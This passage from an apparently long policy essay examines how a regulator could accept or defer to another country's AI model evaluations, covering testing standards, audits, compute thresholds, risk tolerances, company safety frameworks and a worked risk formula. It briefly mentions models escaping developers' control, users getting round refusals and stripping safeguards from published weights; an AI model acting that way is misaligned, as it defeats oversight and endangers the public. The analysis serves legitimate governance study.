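Test Guidelines for AI would be harder to write than those for chemicals. A rat study can follow the same method for every pesticide, but a prompt that works well for one AI model may work badly for another. NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when measuring the most a model can do. An AI guideline could require testers to run each model once in a fixed set-up, then again with the best prompts and tools they could find, much as the ARC Prize Foundation used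 two harnesses. That would cost more, but B would get one score it could compare across models and another closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

The guideline would also have to keep some of its contents secret. The OECD can publish its chemical test methods because publication doesn't change how a pesticide behaves in the test. If testers publish AI test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of later models and distort their results. A workable guideline might publish the method, the scoring rules and a few examples, and leave the actual tasks with government institutes.

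AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing AI has to GLP. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), it sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they want to. SecureBio follows it and adds practices of its own. A fuller AI version of GLP could borrow the study director, the independent quality staff and the archive of raw data from the chemical version. NAAIMES already considers it best practice for testers to write down and approve their plans before they get access to the model, which resembles GLP's signed study plan.

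The standard should also cover the developer's influence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR states that this review didn't change any of its conclusions and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on such information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. B would need to know about terms like these because it can't see a conclusion that a developer has blocked.

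An audit of an AI evaluator could follow the same pattern as a GLP audit. The inspector would choose some test runs, trace the reported score back to the transcripts, and regrade a sample. The inspector would also have to look for missing runs, because an evaluator could make 30 attempts and report only the ten that suited it, and those ten transcripts would look sound. The developer's records of the evaluator's use of the model could show that runs were missing, provided the developer had no reason to help hide them.

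Accreditation could build on the existing system, in which national bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence in testing. But an AI evaluator could follow every procedure and still fail to bring out what a model can do. To check for this, an accreditation body could give each applicant a model whose abilities the body knows and see how many the applicant finds. The Llama exercise was close to such a test because it revealed that one institute's set-up was missing correct answers.

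Repeating a test is easier with AI than with animals, so B could ask to rerun a small random sample of tasks as part of an audit. MAD rules out demands for repeat studies, but rerunning a sample would be far cheaper than repeating the full test. B should expect similar rather than identical results, because a model's answers vary a little even when testers set its randomness to zero.

Access may be the bigger difficulty. To repeat the tests, B would need the same version of the model, possibly without safeguards, and the developer may have replaced that version by then. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to a fixed version so that others can repeat their work. Even the original testers may get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

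### Data from a rival state

Inspections depend on goodwill, and B might not have much towards A. A could understate the dangers of a model from one of its own companies to help it sell abroad, or overstate the dangers of a competitor's model. It could also test a weaker version than the one it lets its own company release.

B can check most easily when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. B can download the model and run the test itself, without asking anyone. The British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way.

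With a closed model, B has to rely on arrangements that make cheating harder. B could supply some tasks that A had not seen before the test, and its observers could watch the runs. A could also give B a digital fingerprint of the tested weights to make a later swap detectable. But this works only if someone can compare the fingerprint with the model running on the company's servers, and a hostile state might not allow that.

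B can treat some results as credible without any of this. If A reports that a model from its own leading company can carry out a serious cyberattack, B could reasonably act on the report straight away, because A has little reason to invent the finding. A report that the same model is harmless needs much more checking. Data from a rival could therefore be useful as a warning long before it is good enough to support a decision to release the model.

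Rivals may also be able to agree on methods before they trust each other's results. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, describes nearly two years of unofficial talks in which experts from the United States, China and other countries explored whether they could agree on how to test weapons and other military systems that use AI. Such agreement would help B interpret a Chinese or American test record, though it would not assure B that the record was honest.

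### Details that testers cannot share

The full transcript is the most useful part of the record for B, but often the most dangerous to send. A transcript of a biological test may contain instructions for making a pathogen, and one from a test of safeguards may show how to defeat them. Others may reveal a company's trade secrets. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, adds that testers should withhold a large part of any question set so that developers can't train their models on it.

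The Canadian institute suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get the aim, the method and the limitations. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers would get the specific weaknesses they need to fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, has a similar scheme for biological tests. It would publish the main findings, share detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses private.

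Both schemes work well for B if A's institute trusts B. They help less if B is outside the network or on bad terms with A, or if the developer gave A the information on condition that A not share it.

STREAM also lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its report if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for it. This is practical, but if A's institute writes that it has read the transcripts and found no cheating, B has A's opinion of the transcripts, not the transcripts themselves. That is reliance rather than data acceptance, and B has to trust A's judgement more as A withholds more detail.

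B could avoid some of this by sending experts to read a random sample of transcripts in a secure room at A's institute, without taking copies. They could draw the sample themselves, so that A couldn't show them only favourable transcripts. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use supervised document rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. They also describe secure computing systems that would let an outsider analyse a model without seeing its contents, but consider these too cumbersome for reliable use on a large scale, so the reading room seems more realistic for now.

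### Results that go out of date

A chemical study stays useful as long as the substance stays the same, so a twenty-year-old rat study still applies to a pesticide made at the same purity today. But a developer can change an AI model in an afternoon, sometimes without changing its name, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

STREAM asks developers to state whether they tested the version they released and, if they tested only another version, to estimate how far its abilities differ from those of the released one. This helps on the day of release but doesn't cover later updates. For those, B could require the company to report each change and rerun an agreed set of tasks. B would keep using the old record as long as the new results were similar.

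Testers would need to make enough attempts in each rerun to detect a change. Ten are too few, as the Claude Mythos Preview results showed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% by the usual statistical standard, testers would need about 40 attempts with each version. For a long simulated cyberattack, that could cost almost as much as a new evaluation.

A record can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model, because the same weights can do more than they did in the test if someone builds a better harness, finds better prompts or spends more on computing. McCaslin and colleagues consider this especially important for models with published weights, because outsiders are likely to keep improving them. The developer can't withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, so B would have to judge from the start what the model might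 do with later improvements.

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability therefore stays valid longer than evidence that it lacks one. If a test shows that a model can take over a company network, better tools won't make that ability disappear, though an update to the model might. A finding that the model can't do this holds only for the version tested and the methods available at the time. B could give a reassuring record an expiry date of a few months and keep acting on a worrying one until new tests gave it a reason to stop.

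## How thresholds and risk tolerances differ

Even with a complete and recent test record, country B's regulator needs rules to decide what to do about a model. These rules cover which models to examine, which abilities call for safeguards, and how much risk to allow. People often call all of them "thresholds", so they are easy to confuse.

A scope threshold determines whether a law applies to a model, and is usually based on the amount of computing used to train it. A capability threshold applies later, when tests show that the model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk an authority will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

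In the invented network test, country A might use two thresholds and one risk tolerance. It might examine the model because training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, and require filters because the model can take over a small company network. It might then allow the release because, with the filters on, it expects additional serious break-ins to stay within its risk tolerance of five a year.

### Which models the laws cover

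Legislators usually measure training in operations, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate the total before anyone tests the model, so it is a convenient way to decide who has to comply. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model must have taken at least 10²³ operations to train, be able to generate language, images or video, and perform a wide range of tasks competently, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold for the heavier duties on models with "systemic risk" is a hundred times higher. *Article 51*, the European Commission's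 online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that this total includes computing used for later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses the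 same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU but fall below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. This gap could matter for smaller developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) judge from published estimates that neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere has trained a model above California's threshold. If B finds no Californian safety documents for a model from either company, that doesn't mean California considered the model harmless.

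The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no computing threshold. A Chinese group wrote the report with contributions from Chinese companies and foreign experts, but it doesn't represent Chinese policy. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and testing models before release. Capability thresholds could catch a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss, but someone may have to test a model just to find out whether the rules cover it.

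### What counts as severe harm

The laws also differ in how they define the harm they are meant to prevent, but none states how much risk is acceptable.

| Text | Computing used in training | Severe harm, in deaths or money | What the company must do | Limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No figure | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None |
| EU code of practice | Covers the same models as the Act | No figure | Proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | The company sets its own |
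| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Much the same as in California | None |
| South Korea's AI law | At least 10²⁶ operations | No figure | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the government | None |

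The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a model's conduct counts if it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft on its own, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

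Summaries of the law, including one by California Legislature staff, sometimes shorten the definition to more than 50 deaths. That leaves out serious injuries and makes the threshold sound much higher than it is. An attack that killed five people and badly injured 60 would be large enough to qualify.

The fifty-person figure also describes how severe a harm must be, without setting how likely it may be. One developer might estimate a 1 in 100 chance per year that its model would contribute to such an attack, and another might estimate 1 in 100,000. California's law doesn't specify whether either chance is too high. The word "material" presumably excludes very remote risks, but nobody has put a number on it. The same staff analysis explains that the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage these risks. MultiState (2025) describes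 the bill as leaving even the capability threshold to the developer's own framework.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to another California Legislature analysis. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The penalty gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company missed a precise target than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

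New York's original bill came closer to setting a risk tolerance. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says it would have required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill didn't put a number on "unreasonable", but regulators and courts would have had to decide what it meant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, and that she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended law covers smaller disasters than the original but leaves more to the developer. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier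 AI models* says both states' laws have developers publish their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it might ask for more detail later.

The EU defines systemic risk more broadly. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) says the definition includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Some of these harms, such as mass manipulation of voters, would be hard to measure in deaths or money. The breadth may be sensible, but it makes the EU's definition difficult to compare with California's. A cyberattack that cost $900 million would fall below California's property threshold but might still be a systemic risk in the EU.

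### How the EU's code treats acceptable risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to make more of a decision about risk than the American laws do. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk and then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

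Under Measure 4.1, the company sets "risk tiers" for each of the main risks. These are measurable levels defined in terms of what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company may also build its probability estimates into the tiers. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method keeps the risk acceptable.

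The company also has to leave a safety margin, which should allow for capabilities that the tests missed, later improvements to the model, and people who get around the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

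A hypothetical company might set its second tier at taking over a small company network and its third at taking over a well-defended hospital network. It might accept a second-tier model if it monitors every user. As a safety margin, it could treat a model as third-tier once it succeeds in two of ten attempts on the hospital network. A model that succeeds in seven of ten attempts on the small network and none on the hospital network could then go on sale. The company would have explained its tiers and its margin, but it might never have said whether it would tolerate two additional break-ins a year or twenty.

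CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own risk tolerance under the code, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance prevents them from loosening it when they want to release a model. This is only partly true, because a company can update its framework and doesn't have to confirm it until two weeks before the model goes on the market. It could therefore raise a tier shortly before a launch. It would have to give the EU AI Office the new version unredacted, with a record of what it changed and why, so the regulator would at least see the change.

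A company can use largely the same framework, and therefore the same risk limits, to comply in Europe and California. Two companies operating in the same country, however, may have quite different limits. Risk tolerance may therefore differ more between companies than between these governments, at least until a government sets its own limit.

### What company thresholds mean

Three leading developers have similar-sounding thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the thresholds Anthropic used in 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so a regulator needs to know which version a developer applied.

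| Company and threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a dangerous agent without human help |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon |
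| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help attackers to make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds describe similar abilities, since both concern helping amateurs with known weapons. Google DeepMind's "critical" level also seems closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, because it covers attackers with limited resources and doesn't require a new kind of weapon. A regulator that matched OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds by name could conclude that a model that helps amateurs make a known poison was as capable as one that helps experts invent a new disease.

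Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on expected harm, so applying it requires estimating risk as well as assessing capability. Two evaluators could agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether it has reached the threshold, because they make different assumptions about who would use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that the company hadn't defined "heightened risk of severe harm".

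Even a clear classification may reveal little about whether a release is safe enough. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI's framework called for halting development at that level until the company had adequate safeguards. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. A foreign regulator could accept that Astra had reached Critical and still want to examine the safeguards, because the decision to release it depended on them.

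Developers also sometimes apply a threshold as a precaution, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. That rating meant that OpenAI was applying the safeguards for that level, not necessarily that tests had confirmed the ability. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If B learned only that the model was below CB-2, it would miss a finding that might seriously worry it.

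Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing some thresholds, such as Meta's, stops a release or further development, while others, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, require stronger safeguards at each level. Under its framework, Meta also considers whether the model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so its model might not cross the threshold if a rival's model could already do the same thing.

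Developers and lawmakers also differ on how large a disaster must be to count. In the frameworks that SaferAI reviewed, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which is close to California's definition. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be catastrophic under California's law and xAI's framework, but far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To comply with California's law, OpenAI's published framework has to cover these smaller disasters as well.

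### The missing risk tolerances

SaferAI assessed frameworks from twelve companies and found none that expressed risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, described how bad a severe harm would be but not what probability of one it would accept. Most capability thresholds were also vague, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and no indication of how much help was meaningful. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around them.

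OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself shows that companies can be more precise. A model meets the threshold if it produces the equivalent of a generation's progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An outsider could at least try to check that. But the threshold describes an ability and doesn't specify how much risk OpenAI would accept from a model that had it.

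British nuclear regulation is much more explicit. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation as unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a common principle in safety regulation. A foreign regulator can see exactly where it disagrees with these limits. If it allows at most 1 in 100,000, a plant that Britain tolerates at 1 in 20,000 is too dangerous by its standard.

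AI companies have a fair excuse for not publishing such numbers. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by combining failure rates for pumps and valves, but there is no record of pandemics caused with AI on which to base a similar estimate. A company that claimed a 1 in 10,000 chance of one would largely be guessing, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The low scores show how far AI companies are from those industries' practices, but they don't show that every company is reckless.

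Even a wide range would be useful if the company wrote out its assumptions. If it gave a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, B could see which assumptions accounted for the gap and whether they held in B.

Without a stated risk tolerance, country B can't tell how much risk a capability threshold allows. Suppose a company requires filters once a model succeeds in half its attempts to take over a small network. A model that succeeds 45% of the time goes on sale without them. This might lead to one additional serious break-in a year in country A, where most companies have security staff, and ten in country B, where few do. By applying the same threshold in both countries, the company has in effect accepted ten times as much risk in B.

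Some companies measure risk against what is already on the market. SaferAI found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allowed them to take rivals' practices into account. Anthropic's version reasoned that if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the overall risk, and so might lower its own requirements. This is reasonable for a single release, since holding back a model does little good if attackers can use another one just like it. The trouble comes when every company does it. If each new release is 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, risk more than doubles after eight releases:

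1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

Each company could truthfully claim to have added only a little risk. A fixed risk tolerance would expose the problem because the limit would not rise with the risk.

### Who can act on a test result

A government could set its own risk tolerance, but it would also need the power to enforce it. Schwab and colleagues looked for that power in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They examined rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

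The study is a draft, and its 22% figure counts minor and major rules equally, so the pattern matters more than the exact number. The prohibitions fit that pattern. They addressed what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a model before they can act. A test that finds a dangerous ability before release may give them no legal grounds to intervene.

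The World Internet Conference's report found similar gaps using different methods. It assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking that companies complied.

Of the laws compared here, the EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 does not let the state reject a model simply because the risk is too high. In most other places, including Britain, a government institute may publish a worrying result and then have to rely on the developer to respond.

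## Why the same test data can support opposite decisions

Suppose countries A and B can both legally block a model, and both accept the same test record as accurate. They can still reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Simple arithmetic shows why, and when one country could safely adopt the other's decision.

### A simple decision rule

A regulator worried about hacking could estimate the harm from a model by multiplying four numbers:

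R = N × (1 − s) × p × q

- N is the number of times a year that people try to misuse the model.
- s is the share of those attempts that the safeguards stop, so 1 − s is the share that gets through.
- p is how often the model succeeds when nothing stops it.
- q is the chance that a success causes serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital.

R is then the expected number of serious incidents a year. The regulator accepts the model if R is no higher than its risk tolerance, T.

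A capability test supplies only p. The test record may also help estimate s, if the testers ran the model with its safeguards on. But N depends on how many criminals want to use the model, q depends on how well hospitals and companies can cope with an attack, and T is a value judgement.

The rule is a considerable simplification. It counts every serious incident in which someone used the model, including some that would have happened anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses this by comparing the result with a baseline of little or no AI. The rule also treats its factors as independent, though attackers skilled enough to get past the safeguards can probably also get more out of the model.

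### An invented case

In this invented case, a model took over a test network in 3 of 10 runs, so both countries use p = 0.3. Both expect 200 attempts to misuse the model each year (N = 200) and expect one in a hundred successful attempts to cause serious harm (q = 0.01).

In country A, the developer checks its customers' identities and monitors what they do. These safeguards stop 95% of attempts, so ten get through and about three succeed:

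R = 200 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03

That is about one serious incident every 33 years. A tolerates 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, so it accepts the model.

In country B, most customers use the model through resellers who check less carefully, and the safeguards stop only 80% of attempts. Forty get through and about 12 succeed:

R = 200 × 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.12

That is about one serious incident every eight years. B tolerates only 0.01 a year, or one a century, so it refuses.

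A and B differ in both their safeguards and their tolerance, but either difference alone would have led to a refusal:

| Share of attempts stopped | Serious incidents a year | With A's tolerance (0.05) | With B's tolerance (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in A | 0.03 | Accept | Refuse |
| 80%, as in B | 0.12 | Refuse | Refuse |

By the same calculation, B could accept the model without changing its tolerance if the safeguards stopped about 98.3% of attempts. B might therefore do better to negotiate with the developer about resellers than to argue with A about the test.

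*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to compare companies' thresholds for dangerous abilities. The rule multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then adjusts the result for how people access the model. Public access through an online service counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and releasing the weights can count as more because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

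On the same test results, a model could be too dangerous for public release but possibly acceptable for a small group of vetted customers. One estimate is that public access to a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add roughly $68 billion a year in cybercrime. Access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm to $1 billion a year, and to about 0.74% to keep it to $500 million.

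The dollar figures are only illustrations, because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves. The finding that public access would exceed the $1 billion limit is more reliable. It rests partly on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and it would still hold if the cost were $100 billion, which is as low as it could be. Whether vetted access would be safe enough depends much more on the researchers' assumptions.

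Companies' own rules have already led to different responses to similar evidence. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it, according to Anterola and colleagues. (Anthropic could still take precautions that its policy didn't require.)

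### What ten runs leave uncertain

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs may have a true success rate well above or below 30%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty in a small sample, runs from about 0.11 to 0.60, so A's estimate of R runs from about 0.011 to 0.060 serious incidents a year. If A uses its best estimate of 0.03, it accepts the model. A third regulator with the same safeguards and tolerance might use the upper end, 0.060, and refuse it.

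The safety margin in the EU's code of practice favours the more cautious approach. According to the text that Kyrychenko and colleagues quote, the margin must also account for how accurate similar past assessments were.

More testing could resolve this disagreement. If the model succeeded in 9 of 30 runs, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 0.48 and A's highest estimate to 0.048 incidents a year, just within its tolerance. But more runs probably wouldn't change B's decision. Even at the lower end of the original interval, B would expect 0.043 incidents a year, over four times what it tolerates. B could accept the model with its current safeguards only if the true success rate were 2.5% or less.

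Anterola and colleagues use the lower end of an interval for a different purpose, which is to keep one lucky run from deciding whether a model gets extra safeguards. They propose adding the safeguards once the lower end of the interval for the model's success rate on the simulated attack is above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards.

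The other factors may be even less certain than p. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built from much the same factors, with N split into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor, discussed their differences and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers can. But the disagreement suggests that two countries with the same test data might differ most about a number the test doesn't measure. If B's analysts expected 2,000 attempts a year instead of 200, their estimate of the harm would be ten times as high.

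Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, and A and B could use the rule for the same purpose.

### When one country can adopt the other's decision

The rule's arithmetic also gives the conditions under which deference would work, listed below. No published study of AI regulation appears to set them out in this form.

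Suppose A and B have the same exposure, so R is the same in both, and they measure risk on the same scale. A tolerates 0.05 serious incidents a year and B tolerates 0.01. If B clears a model, R is at most 0.01, which is below A's limit, so A can clear the model without doing its own assessment. If A refuses a model, R is above 0.05, which is also above B's limit, so B can refuse it too.

In the other two cases, one decision doesn't determine the other. If A clears a model, B learns only that R is at most 0.05, so it could be 0.005 or 0.04. If B refuses a model, A learns only that R is above 0.01.

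| Foreign decision | What the other country can do |
|---|---|
| B, the stricter country, clears the model | A can clear it |
| B refuses it | A has to decide for itself |
| A, the laxer country, clears it | B has to decide for itself |
| A refuses it | B can refuse it |

Differences in tolerance therefore rule out deference in only half the cases, but the benefits are uneven. A can adopt B's clearances and get useful models onto its market sooner, while B can adopt only A's refusals. Countries that tolerate more risk would tend to save work, leaving most of it to the strictest regulators.

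Deference can work even when the two countries' exposure differs. A's tolerance is five times B's, so A can adopt B's clearances as long as A's expected harm is no more than five times B's. The same limit applies when B adopts A's refusals. In the invented case, A expects a quarter of the harm that B does, so both kinds of deference would work.

B could also ask A to judge the model by B's tolerance. A's analysts would put B's safeguards into the calculation and check whether the result was at most 0.01. B would then be accepting a foreign conclusion based on B's own values. Europe already does something similar when it accepts an American finding that an aircraft system is safe enough, because both sides' design rules allow nearly the same risk.

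All this assumes that B trusts A's work, which can be a mistake even after decades of cooperation, as the 737 MAX showed. It also assumes that the countries know which of them is stricter, but few authorities or companies have quantified the AI risk they will accept. A's government may also have reached no conclusion of its own, in which case B would be deferring to the developer's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no established mechanism exists for checking developers' judgements before a release.

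### When deference fails

Two countries may rank risks differently, so that neither is stricter overall. Suppose country A tolerates 0.05 serious computer break-ins a year but only 0.001 mass poisonings, while country B tolerates 0.01 break-ins and 0.005 poisonings. A new model is expected to cause 0.008 break-ins and 0.003 poisonings a year. B clears it because both figures are within B's limits. If A considered B stricter because of B's rules on hacking, A might adopt that clearance and accept three times as many poisonings as its own limit allows.

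A and B could avoid this by comparing tolerances one risk at a time, so that A adopts B's conclusions on hacking and reaches its own on poisons. This works only if both countries judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach from traditional risk management in which a regulator may accept one risk because an equal or greater risk has fallen elsewhere. If B reasons this way, it might clear a model that exceeds its usual limit on hacking, and A couldn't tell from the clearance alone.

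Ziosi and colleagues point out that financial losses, physical injuries, loss of trust in society and violations of people's rights may seem impossible to add up, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Governments also have different priorities. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), some jurisdictions stress capability thresholds, while others stress control over access or human oversight. If B requires human oversight and A never assessed it, B can't rely on A's clearance for that requirement, however strict A is about everything else.

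Deference can also fail when the same model has different safeguards in different places. Suppose the developer sells the model in B only to vetted companies, with safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. B now expects 0.006 serious incidents a year and clears the model. The developer then sells it in A through careless resellers, where the safeguards stop only 80% of attempts. A would expect 0.12 incidents a year, which is more than it tolerates, even though B is the stricter country. That is 20 times B's expected harm, far above the limit of five times.

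B's clearance must therefore state which safeguards it depends on, and someone in A must check that they are in place. The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluations distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, which would at least show A how much the clearance depends on them. Checking the safeguards is harder. Anterola and colleagues would want to know how often false identities pass identity checks, how often monitoring misses misuse, how easily users can talk the model out of refusing, and whether banned customers can buy access through someone else. They warn that public data on some of these questions may not exist.

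### Harm that crosses borders

Someone in country A can use an AI model to attack a hospital in country B, even if B has banned the model. The discussion so far has left out this kind of harm by assuming that each country's decision affects only itself. That assumption is roughly true for many chemicals, whose risks depend on local exposure, as Doa and Schweer stress.

Suppose that in the invented case, A counted only victims within its own borders when it cleared the model, and that people with access in A would also cause 0.01 serious incidents a year in B. Those incidents would use up B's entire tolerance even though B refused the model. B's regulator could do nothing about them under B's law, and A's regulator would have no reason to count them under A's law.

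The problem is worse if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, so s falls to roughly zero:

R = 200 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.6

That is 12 times what A tolerates and 60 times what B tolerates, so both would refuse. But if a third country with a higher tolerance, one serious incident a year, allows the release, it in effect decides for all three, because people everywhere can download the model. Expected harm in A and B then rises to about 0.6 serious incidents a year each, and neither can reverse it because nobody can recall the copies.

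*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly describes the risks from published weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". It puts the best open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and argues that coalitions can usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries can. But the report is about research priorities and doesn't propose that governments decide jointly on releases. Joint decisions are a reasonable inference, since a purely national decision about published weights leaves out most of the people it affects.

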